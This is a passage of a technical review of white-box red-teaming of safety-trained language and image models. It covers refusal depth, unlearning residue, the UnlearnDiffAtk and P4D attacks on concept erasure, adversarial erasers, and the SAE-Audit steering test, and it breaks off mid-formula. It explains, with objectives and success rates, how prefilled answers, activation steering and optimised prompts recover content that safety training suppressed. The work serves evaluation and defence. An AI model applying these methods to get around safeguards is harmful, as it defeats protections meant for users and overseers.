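# Finding failures of safety training from inside the model: methods, evidence and guarantees

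## What safety training changes in a model, and what a tester can see

Safety training is any training meant to stop an AI model from producing certain content, such as weapon-making instructions, private facts about a person or pictures in a living artist's style. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to write or draw from very large collections of text and images, which often contain the unwanted material. Safety-trained models refuse most plain requests for such content but are less reliable when someone disguises the request.

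Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail to find its weaknesses. In much of this work, testers only send prompts and read the answers. But anyone with a copy of the model can also read every number it computes while producing an answer. A self-derived attack uses such signals from the tested model to guide the search for failures. Whether these attacks support stronger guarantees than outside testing depends on how the models compute, how safety training changes that computation, and what a given test is supposed to prove.

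### From prompt to answer, and from noise to picture

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the layers of a transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In each layer an attention module moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both modules add their result to what was already there:

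$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The activations $h_\ell$ are the list of numbers that a network computes at internal layer $\ell$ for a given input.

After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, attaches it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

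$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the opening words of an answer influence everything that follows. Softmax, the standard function for converting a model's scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. Training can therefore make an answer extremely rare, but not impossible.

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) explains the process for Stable Diffusion, a widely studied model. During training, an encoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers. The training program mixes random noise $n$ into the array, and a network $\Phi$ predicts that noise from the noisy array $z_t$ and a numerical encoding $c$ of the picture's caption.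 Training lowers the average squared error, $\lVert n - \Phi(z_t, c)\rVert^2$.

To draw something new, the model begins with pure noise, predicts the noise, removes some of it and repeats. At every step it makes the prediction twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ($\varnothing$), and exaggerates the difference by a factor $\alpha$ greater than 1:

$$\tilde\Phi(z_t, c) = \Phi(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,[\Phi(z_t, c) - \Phi(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

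This exaggeration, called guidance, pulls the emerging picture towards the prompt. A decoder turns the finished array into pixels.

### Refusal training, unlearning and concept erasure

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI has done this. The model first learns to copy good example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards it for refusing or complying correctly. The resulting behavior was brittle. OpenAI's o3 model refused one technical request but fully answered a reworded request for the same information, because the second wording gave no clear sign of bad intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score for the answer itself, so an unsafe answer gets no reward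 however useful it is. Both schemes score only what the model writes during training, not what else it could still write.

A model can satisfy such a reward with a small change. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma models before and after safety training. On harmful answers, the two versions' token probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful output on 68.6% of test requests, but on only 2.1% when the experimenters supplied the opening words of an apology and refusal. When they gave the safety-trained models the start of a harmful answer, harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. The training had mostly made the models unlikely to begin a harmful answer, but they could still continue one.

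These are small, old models, and the effect of safety training also depends on the method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three newer open models to refuse in three ways: by imitating example answers, by imitating answers with written reasoning, and by learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On one set of harmful requests, attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded 65.5% of the time before safety training and 34.3%, 6.7% and 1.2% after the three methods, respectively. On a set of adversarial prompts, meaning inputs chosen to make a model produce what its safety training should prevent, the figures were 55.5% before and 47.8%, 45.3% and 21.8% after. Learning from pairs lowered the success rate most, but it also used a somewhat different training set. Nguyen and colleagues traced which layers influenced refusal and found effects in the first layer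 in nearly every case, which suggests that the models' representation of harm dates from before safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that such evidence comes from selected models and does not establish that safety training changes only the style of answers.

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the usual objective as a weighted sum:

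$$J = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \gamma\,\Omega$$

The term $L_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the material to forget, $L_r$ falls as it gets better on the material to keep, and $\Omega$ penalises large changes from the original model. A model that still holds a fact but no longer produces it when asked can score as well as one that has lost it. Xu and colleagues contrast this objective with exact unlearning, which requires the procedure to yield the same distribution of models as retraining from scratch without the unwanted data. Matching a retrained model's answers on a finite set of prompts does not meet that standard.

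Experiments suggest that a model can keep residual knowledge, which is knowledge it can still produce or use after training meant to remove it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearned facts remained recoverable, and that questions chaining several facts together often recovered them more easily than direct questions did. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered unlearned knowledge by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour. The experimenters computed the vector without using the facts they later tested, so the vector itself is unlikely to have supplied the answers.

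Concept erasure edits an image model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content. In the general recipe that Kim and Qi give, developers take the encoding of the concept to erase, for instance a painter's name, and the encoding of a bland substitute such as "artist". They then adjust the weights $\theta$ until the edited model treats the name as the original model $\Phi_0$ treated the substitute:

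$$\min_\theta \lVert \Phi_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{erase}}) - \Phi_0(z_t, c_{\text{target}})\rVert^2$$

The formula constrains what the model does with encodings of the painter's name, but not with other encodings that lead to the same pictures.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes between methods that divert a model away from a concept and methods that destroy the concept. After ESD-x, which retrains only the layers that connect the prompt to the picture, the erased concept appeared in 3.6% of images from plain prompts, but in 65.9% when a search adjusted the prompt's encoding directly. The same search recovered the concept in only 0.6% of images from a model edited by gradient ascent, a method that pushes directly against the concept, so the encoding alone was not enough to supply the concept there. However, that model had also become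 much worse at drawing unrelated things, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) looked for starting noise from which edited models could rebuild pictures of the erased concept, and concluded that many earlier methods had not truly erased anything.

### What a tester can reach

A black-box tester can send inputs to a model and read the outputs. A white-box tester can also read its weights, gradients and activations, and can retrain it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses these definitions and places grey-box access, such as access to token probabilities, in between. Black-box testers can write prompts by hand, run automated searches that keep the prompts that work, and reuse attacks developed on another model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders who test the leading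 companies' systems have often had only black-box access, and even that depended on the developer's consent.

White-box access also lets a tester compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each input or weight would change a chosen score. If the score is the probability that the model begins to comply, for instance, the gradient shows which changes to the input should raise it. Gradients are an imperfect guide for text, because they describe tiny changes and a token can only be replaced whole. The tester still has to run the model on a candidate prompt to see whether the score actually rises.

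Activations are useful because they can differ even when outputs are the same. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction" in activation space that separates prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether that direction also represents harm. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input. Activations at the first point grouped by whether the prompt was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it, while those at the second grouped by whether the model would refuse.

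Zhao and colleagues then added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm, and steered the model along each direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at no. This is better evidence than the grouping alone because it shows how changing each representation affects the model's judgment.

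A model can still recognise what its training taught it not to produce, and a tester can use that ability. On one model, a detector built from the harmfulness signal caught 75% of prompts that used persuasion to get past refusal, against 17.8% for a separate safety classifier. The signal also survived retraining that made the model accept harmful requests. However, *HARC* (2026) compared several families of attack and found that one suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, while another suppressed both, so its prompts looked much like innocent ones inside the model.

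### What an attack success rate measures

Testers usually summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack produces the prohibited output, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model. Its errors go straight into the result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how. If the true rate is $\alpha$, and the judge correctly counts a share TPR of real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of real failures, the expected rate is

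$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

A judge can make one system look clearly less safe than another even when the two are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. For example, two systems might both fail on exactly half the test cases, with the judge 80% accurate on each. On system A, the judge correctly flags 76% of the failures and wrongly flags 16% of the other cases, so it reports a failure rate of 46%. On system B, it correctly flags 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 30% of the other cases, so it reports a failure rate of 60%.

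Real judges behave like this. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave identical outputs from two Llama models under one attack to eight automated judges and one human annotator. Three of the results:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

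The HarmBench classifier missed many fake-news answers from Llama 3, and OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals that mentioned weapons. Two papers that each used one of these classifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether Llama 3 is the more robust model. The cutoff also affects the measured success rate. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when Wan and colleagues counted only scores of 5 instead of 3 or higher. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth.

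### Four claims a test might support

The weakest claim a tester can make is that a failure exists. One prohibited output establishes this, however the tester found the prompt, as long as the judge is right that the output is prohibited.

A tester may instead claim that failures have a certain probability on stated inputs. This needs a defined population of requests, a fair sample from it, and a fixed number of tries for each request. Prompts that a search selected because the model fails on them can't be used for the estimate. The number of tries matters because a request that succeeds with probability $p$ on one try succeeds at least once in $K$ tries with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$ and 392 tries, a number that Chouldechova and colleagues take from a published attack, this probability is 98%. They also put 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model fifty times each, at a setting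 that makes its answers more random, and the judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests.

Measurements inside a model may also predict how well attacks on it will work. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measured residual knowledge inside unlearned models and found that it rose with the success rate of attacks on them. If this relation holds up, a quick internal measurement can identify models that need more intensive testing. But the correlation comes from models with up to 7 billion parameters and may not hold for larger ones, and it does not set an upper limit on any single model's failures.

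The most demanding claim is that no failure exists in a defined class, such as all prompts that differ from a given prompt by at most ten characters. A certificate proves that a system resists every attack in such a class, given stated assumptions. When a language model picks tokens at random, almost any answer has some tiny probability, so the claim also needs a definition of failure. The definition might set a limit on the probability of an unsafe answer or fix the rule for picking tokens.

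A long search that finds no failures is far from a proof that none exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ different prompts of twenty tokens, and a search can try only a tiny fraction of them. Random sampling can show that failures are probably rare. If a thousand independent draws produce no failure, a failure rate above about 0.3% is unlikely on the population of inputs sampled. But this does not rule out an attack, because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and needs only one that works.

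A search guided by gradients uses its attempts more efficiently, but it can get stuck on a prompt that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. It may also optimize the wrong score. Lu and colleagues ran two guided searches on image models edited with RECE, a concept-erasure method. One recovered the erased concept in 7.2% of images and the other in 58.2%, so a tester who had run only the first would have thought the erasure fairly sound.

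Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot verify that it lacks one. They propose studying the model's internal mechanism to verify absence, but concede that accounts of a mechanism are often incomplete. Finding and blocking one route to an output inside a model does not show that it was the only route. To establish absence, a tester has to either check every member of the class, which is possible only when the class is small, or prove something about the unchecked members.

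## UnlearnDiffAtk: an image model's own denoising error as the guide

UnlearnDiffAtk is an automated search for prompts that make an image model draw something its developers tried to erase. Other searches of this kind use a second model for guidance. In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) instead used the image model's own error when it removes noise from a picture of the erased concept. This error can guide a search because it also measures how well a prompt describes a picture.

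### A denoiser that is also a classifier

Anyone with a diffusion model's weights $\theta$ can compute its training error for one picture $x$ and any prompt $c$:

$$E_\theta(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\,\lVert n - \Phi_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the encoded picture with random noise $n$ mixed in at noise level $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random choices of $n$ and $t$. A prompt that matches the picture gives the network information about what is under the noise, so if the picture shows a church, the error is usually lower for "a photo of a church" than for "a photo of a dog".

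Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used this to sort pictures into classes without any further training. Given a list of candidate prompts, Bayes' rule says how probable each one is for a picture:

$$p(c_i \mid x) = \frac{p(c_i)\,p(x \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p(x \mid c_j)}$$

If all the prompts are equally likely beforehand, the terms $p(c)$ cancel. What remains is $p(x \mid c)$, the probability that the model would draw this picture from that prompt. Computing it exactly is impractical, because it would mean adding up every possible path from pure noise to the picture. But diffusion training works by raising a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability, and the bound is roughly a constant minus a weighted sum of denoising errors. Li and colleagues put the bound in place of the logarithm and gave every noise level the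 same weight:

$$p(c_i \mid x) \approx \frac{\exp(-E_\theta(c_i))}{\sum_j \exp(-E_\theta(c_j))}$$

The exact bound weights each noise level differently, as *A Score-Based Density Formula, with Applications in Diffusion Generative Models* (2024) sets out, but Li and colleagues found that unequal weights made the classifier less accurate. Equal weights change the scale of the errors, so the results are safer to read as a ranking of prompts than as true probabilities.

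Suppose the picture is a Van Gogh landscape and the two candidates are "a Van Gogh painting" and "a photograph", with invented errors of 2.0 and 3.0. Then $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and $e^{-3} \approx 0.050$, so the first prompt gets $0.135 / (0.135 + 0.050)$, or about 73%. If a harder picture added 5 to both errors, the first prompt would still get 73%, because only the difference between the errors matters.

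Comparing errors between prompts also makes the method workable. For a photo of a Great Pyrenees dog, the denoising error varied widely from one noise sample to the next, but the gap between the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" was much steadier. Li and colleagues therefore tested every prompt on the same noise samples. Recent work, such as *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), a study of these classifiers' biases, still chooses the prompt with the lowest error.

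### From the classifier to the attack

Concept erasure raises the error for the erased prompt. In the example, the error for "a Van Gogh painting" might rise from 2.0 to 3.4 while the error for "a photograph" stays at 3.0. The classifier now gives the Van Gogh prompt a probability of only 40%. If a search finds a few extra words that lower the error to 2.2, the probability rises to 69%. The erased model again scores the prompt as a good description of a Van Gogh, and it may draw one when given that prompt.

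Zhang and colleagues start from this idea. They fix a target picture $x$ that shows the erased concept and look for the prompt $c'$ to which the erased model gives the highest probability:

$$\max_{c'}\; p_\theta(c' \mid x)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the classifier formula by $\exp(-E_\theta(c'))$ turns this into an equivalent problem:

$$\min_{c'}\; \sum_j \exp\big(E_\theta(c') - E_\theta(c_j)\big)$$

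In this form the search would need a list of comparison prompts $c_j$ and an error estimate for each of them. Zhang and colleagues remove the list with a convexity bound. The exponential function is convex, meaning that its value at the midpoint of two numbers is never more than the average of its values at the two numbers. Taking $2E_\theta(c')$ and $-2E_\theta(c_j)$ as the two numbers gives

$$\exp\big(E_\theta(c') - E_\theta(c_j)\big) \le \tfrac12 \exp\big(2E_\theta(c')\big) + \tfrac12 \exp\big(-2E_\theta(c_j)\big)$$

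The second term on the right doesn't contain $c'$, so no choice of adversarial prompt can change it, and the search can ignore it. The first term rises and falls with $E_\theta(c')$. This leaves

$$\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\,\lVert n - \Phi_\theta(z_t, c')\rVert^2$$

The bound can be very loose. With errors of 2.2 and 3.0, the left side is 0.45 and the right side is about 41. Lowering a loose upper bound need not lower the quantity under it, but the argument does not depend on the bound. Zhang and colleagues point out that the simplification is exact with a single comparison prompt. It is in fact exact for any fixed list of them, because $\exp(E_\theta(c'))$ is a common factor of all the comparison terms and the rest of each term is constant. The prompt with the lowest denoising error therefore also has the highest probability.

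The final objective is the model's training loss, but the attack holds the weights fixed and lowers the loss by adjusting the prompt, which takes the place of the training caption. Because a prompt consists of whole tokens, the search follows the gradient in the space of token encodings and then moves to the nearest real tokens. It adjusts only three to five tokens, which it places in front of the original prompt.

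A low error does not guarantee a successful attack. The search measures how well the model removes noise from one existing picture, but an attacker needs the model to generate a new one from pure noise. An unrelated prompt could also have a lower error on the same picture. So the tester has to generate an image with each prompt and check what it shows.

### What the search takes from outside

Prompting4Debugging (P4D), which Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, developed at about the same time, compares the erased model with the original. It starts from a prompt $c$ that makes the original model $\Phi_0$ draw the unwanted content, and looks for a prompt $c'$ that makes the erased model predict the same noise:

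$$\min_{c'}\; \lVert \Phi_0(z_t, c) - \Phi_\theta(z_t, c')\rVert^2$$

UnlearnDiffAtk replaces the original model's prediction with the noise that the tester actually added, so the tester doesn't have to run the original model or even have a copy. Developers usually have one anyway, so they mainly save computing time. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model may be unable to use P4D.

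Chin and colleagues also found that some safety mechanisms make failures harder to find without removing them. When they switched such a mechanism off during the search, they found working prompts more easily, and those prompts still worked with the mechanism back on. A search can therefore fail because the mechanism has disrupted the signal that guides it.

UnlearnDiffAtk also needs outside help, in the form of a picture of the erased concept, which usually came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. The source of the picture seems to matter little. With pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead, the attack's success rate against one eraser changed from 76.05% to 73.94% for nudity and from 32% to 34% for Van Gogh's style, and stayed at 60% for churches. In a few examples, pictures from the internet also worked.

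The other outside component is a classifier that scores the results but is not used in the search. For nudity, Zhang and colleagues used NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts. For Van Gogh's style, they used a classifier of 129 painting styles, and for churches and parachutes, a standard object classifier.

### Results on Erased Stable Diffusion

The main target was Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), one of the strongest erasers at the time. Each row below covers 50 prompts, except the nudity row, which covers 142. For Van Gogh, "top-1" counts an image if the classifier ranks his style first, and "top-3" if it ranks his style among the first three.

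| Erased concept | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 20.42% | 69.71% | 76.05% |
| Van Gogh, top-1 | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Van Gogh, top-3 | 16% | 78% | 76% |
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% |

The totals include prompts that already worked without an attack. For nudity, 29 of the 142 prompts worked unchanged and 108 worked in total, so UnlearnDiffAtk added 79 of the 113 prompts that ESD had blocked (70%). P4D added 70 prompts, nine fewer. The two attacks differed by three prompts for parachutes and one for Van Gogh top-1, and by less than one percentage point on violence and illegal activity.

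UnlearnDiffAtk's advantage over P4D is clearer in speed. On one graphics processor, it took 26.29 minutes per prompt for nudity and similar concepts, while P4D took 34.70. The times were 38.87 and 50.79 minutes for Van Gogh, and 31.32 and 43.65 minutes for objects. Even with UnlearnDiffAtk, the 142 nudity prompts would take about 62 hours.

Zhang and colleagues also tried random text in place of the optimised tokens, with up to 40 tries per prompt, and succeeded on 57.75% of the nudity prompts. Random text needs no gradients, so a black-box tester could have found most of these failures. Access to the model's internals raised the rate by a further 18 points, which is a real gain but much smaller than the gap between 20% and 76% suggests. The comparison covers only one concept and one eraser, and guided search might help more on a model that fails less often.

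The choice of judge matters more than the choice of attack. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ESD under UnlearnDiffAtk and found a success rate of 76.1% when NudeNet was the judge, but 5.6% under a stricter rule that added a vision-language model and counted only clearly recognisable explicit anatomy. NudeNet had also flagged censored images, male torsos, armour and puppets. On 83 labelled images, the stricter rule produced no false positives but missed 4 of 19 real cases.

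Part of the drop comes from a narrower definition of failure, which also lowers the rate for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 under the same attack, from 100% to 39.8%. ESD therefore prevents about a quarter of the failures by NudeNet's count and about 86% by the stricter count.

### Erasers that train against the search

These results are for early erasers on a model from 2022. Researchers have since built similar searches into the erasure process through adversarial training, which alternates between finding an input that recovers the concept and training the model on that input.

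ESD trains the erased model to give the following prediction for the concept's encoding $c$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $\eta$ sets the strength:

$$\Phi_0(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,[\Phi_0(z_t, c) - \Phi_0(z_t, \varnothing)]$$

This has the form of the guidance formula with the sign reversed, so the prompt pushes the picture away from the concept. But ESD trains the model to do this only at the encoding $c$. *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) extends the training to nearby encodings $c + \delta$. At each training step, it searches for the small change $\delta$ that most lowers the denoising error on a picture of the concept, and trains the model to give the ESD prediction there too. The search uses a single noise level to save time, after Kim and colleagues checked that such a search could recover erased nudity from ESD.

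RACE lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 36% to 4% for Van Gogh, from 68% to 38% for churches and from 80% to 47% for nudity, but it also damaged unrelated pictures. Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of image quality, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. For nudity, RACE raised FID from 18.88 to 25.16. When Kim and colleagues also erased close synonyms, FID rose to 30.97 but the attack's success rate fell by only one more point. After RACE erased parachutes, a classifier correctly identified 41% of other objects, against 57% after plain ESD.

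*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes AdvUnlearn, which treats concept erasure as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker uses P4D's objective to find an adversarial prompt, and the defender updates the model to erase the concept under that prompt. The simplest version lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success on nudity from 73.24% to 43.48%, but worsened FID from 18.18 to 26.48. This is probably because ESD's objective does nothing to protect ordinary images, so erasing the concept more strongly also degrades them.

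Zhang, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's response to harmless prompts. This brought FID back to 19.88, but the attack's success rate rose again to 64.79%. Much of the final improvement came from training the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, instead of the denoising network that ESD had changed. With this change, AdvUnlearn reduced the success rate to 21.13% with an FID of 19.34, though pictures matched their prompts a little less well than after ESD. The search also makes training slow, since 1,000 steps at 79 seconds each take about 22 hours. A faster version with a one-step search takes under three and a half hours, but the attack then succeeds 28.87% of the time.

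Developers can install the trained text encoder in other models without further training. Doing so lowered the attack's success rate from 95.74% to 16.20% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a closely related model, but only from 90.14% to 61.27% on DreamShaper, a more distantly related one.

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, traced some of the remaining failures to the searches inside these erasers, which use too few noise samples per step to estimate the denoising error well. RACE draws one sample and keeps it for the whole search, while AdvUnlearn draws a new one at each step. On partly erased models, a search with ten samples per step found encodings whose pictures resembled the erased concept more closely than those from either method's search. An eraser that trains on the poorer encodings can leave part of the concept untouched.

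The paper's own eraser, S-GRACE, uses the same one-sample search but adds a term that keeps the encoding close in meaning to the concept, as measured by the original text encoder. S-GRACE erased a concept in about four minutes. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it on 12.68% of the nudity prompts, compared with 73.94% without the added term.

A low attack success rate means little without a measure of image quality. In another test, Yin and colleagues removed the term that steers the erased concept towards a similar harmless one, and the attack never succeeded. But the model could no longer draw coherent pictures of anything, and its FID rose from 15.01 to 91.12.

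Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AEGIS* that erasing "nudity" with ESD strongly changed the model's response to "naked" but barely changed its response to "sexual" or "erotic". AEGIS therefore searches for an encoding near the centre of the whole family of related words and uses it to set the erasure target. It also adjusts the training updates when erasing the concept conflicts with keeping the weights close to the original. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AEGIS on 8.45% of nudity prompts, and the erased model's FID was 17.43, compared with 16.7 for the original model. Unlike AdvUnlearn, AEGIS changes the denoising network.

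Nudity and painting styles are the favourable cases. Yin and colleagues report these success rates for UnlearnDiffAtk on broader kinds of content:

| Eraser | Nudity | Violence | Illegal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 80.00% | 79.00% | 85.00% |
| RACE | 47.00% | 68.00% | 80.00% |
| S-GRACE | 12.68% | 37.62% | 73.47% |

Yin and colleagues suggest that violence and illegal activity have more complex meanings. Crimes can look very different from one another, so no small region of encodings contains all the prompts that produce images of them.

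Small differences between erasers' published scores are not very reliable, because scores for the same eraser vary between papers and between judges. For STEREO, another eraser with adversarial training, Yin and colleagues report a 30.99% success rate on nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk, and Li and colleagues report 14.08%. Xiang and colleagues report 25.4% with NudeNet and 0% with their stricter judge.

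### What training against prompts leaves in the model

An eraser that trains against prompts may not protect against other kinds of attack. Xiang and colleagues tested several erasers against both. After AdvUnlearn had erased Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered it in 2% of cases, an attack that learns a new input encoding from example pictures recovered it in 44%, and a text-free search for starting noise recovered it in 68%. Against STEREO, the first two attacks recovered the style in 0% and 4% of cases, but the text-free search still recovered it in 46%. When STEREO had erased a celebrity's face, the first two attacks never succeeded, but the text-free search succeeded in 94% of cases.

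For AdvUnlearn this is unsurprising, since it changes only the text encoder and leaves the network that draws the picture as it was.

VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues' own eraser, trains on pictures instead of adversarial prompts. They took pictures that show the concept and edited it out, for example by adding clothes or replacing a face. If $z$ is the encoded original, $\bar z$ the edited version and $z_t = a_t z + s_t n$ the original with noise mixed in, the model learns to predict

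$$n^* = \frac{z_t - a_t \bar z}{s_t} = n + \frac{a_t}{s_t}\,(z - \bar z)$$

Removing $n^*$ from the noisy original leads to the edited picture. A model that has learned this target no longer predicts the true noise $n$ on a picture of the concept, so the error that guides UnlearnDiffAtk is larger the more the two pictures differ. Xiang and colleagues train the model to do this both with the picture's caption and with an empty prompt. After training with captions alone, the text-free search still recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases, but adding the empty prompt reduced this to 0%. A further term that preserves the edited pictures lowered FID from 22.0 to 14.7, close to the original model's 14.0.

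None of the seven attacks tested recovered Van Gogh's style from the finished model, and success rates for the celebrity's face were at most 8%. For nudity, the highest rate was 0.1% with the stricter judge, but 30.5% under UnlearnDiffAtk when NudeNet was the judge. The Van Gogh tests used only 50 cases, so even if those were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 6%. The attacks also predate VisualErase, and an attacker who knows how it works could design a search with a different guide, just as the text-free search got past erasers that had stopped UnlearnDiffAtk.

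## SAE-Audit and other tests for concepts left inside image models

Some erased models resist adversarial prompts but still redraw the erased concept from a well-chosen starting noise. This raises the question of whether the eraser diverted the model from the concept or destroyed it, the distinction that Lu and colleagues draw. Bayes' rule makes it precise. The probability that a model draws picture $x$ from prompt $c$ is

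$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$$

The factor $p(c \mid x)$ measures how well the prompt fits the picture. An eraser that lowers only this factor produces avoidance, where the prompt no longer leads to the picture but the model may still produce it another way. Removal means lowering $p(x)$, the probability of drawing the picture with no prompt, for every picture of the concept. Plain prompts can't distinguish avoidance from removal, because either change makes the product $p(c \mid x)\,p(x)$ small. Lu and colleagues therefore tested edited models by giving them visual context, disturbing the denoising path, or guiding the denoising with a classifier.

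*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAE-Audit. This test adds a fixed vector to the edited model's activations while the model generates an image, and checks whether the erased concept comes back.

### How SAE-Audit builds its vector

At each position in the picture, an image model's activation is a list of hundreds of numbers, and a single number in it rarely corresponds to anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. Its encoder scores every feature, keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

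$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

Here $h$ is the activation after rescaling, $z$ is the list of scores and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$. Shi and colleagues set $K$ to 32 and used four times as many features as the activation has numbers, so the autoencoder describes an activation of 1,280 numbers with at most 32 of 5,120 features. They trained the autoencoders only on the original model and applied them to both models, so both are described with the same features, which the erasure did not affect.

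The prompts were written in pairs that differ only in the target, to separate the concept from its surroundings. One prompt asks for a cat on a busy city sidewalk, and its partner asks for a dog in the same place. Another asks for a landscape in Van Gogh's style, and its partner asks for a realist painting of the same landscape. Each concept has twenty pairs spread over five kinds of scene, and each pair is run with ten random seeds. Three kinds of scene are used to find the features, a fourth to set the strength of the vector, and the fifth to run the final test.

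A case counts only if the original model draws the target concept when asked and not otherwise, and the edited model does not draw it when asked. The edited model still drew the concept in 21% of all cases, so those cases do not count. Six erasure methods and 13 concepts gave 78 combinations, and 67 of them had enough usable cases to test.

The next step is to find features that the erasure weakened. For each feature $i$, let $\mu_{N,i}$ be the average difference between its scores for the target prompt and the partner prompt in the original model, $s_i$ the standard deviation of that difference, and $\mu_{E,i}$ the average difference in the edited model. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the ranking is

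$$A_i = \frac{|\mu_{N,i}|}{s_i}, \qquad R_i = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mu_{E,i}}{\mu_{N,i}},\,0,\,1\right), \qquad V_i = A_i\,(1 - R_i)$$

$A_i$ is high when the feature reliably separates cats from dogs in the original model. $R_i$ is the share of that difference that survives erasure, limited to the range 0 to 1. Suppose a feature scores 2.0 higher for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so $A_i = 4$. If erasure cuts the difference to 0.2, then $R_i = 0.1$ and $V_i = 3.6$. If the difference falls only to 1.8, $V_i$ is 0.4. The audit takes the ten highest-ranking features at each of three places in the network.

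It then adds the original model's values for these features to the edited model's activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma \odot (W_d\,\pi)$$

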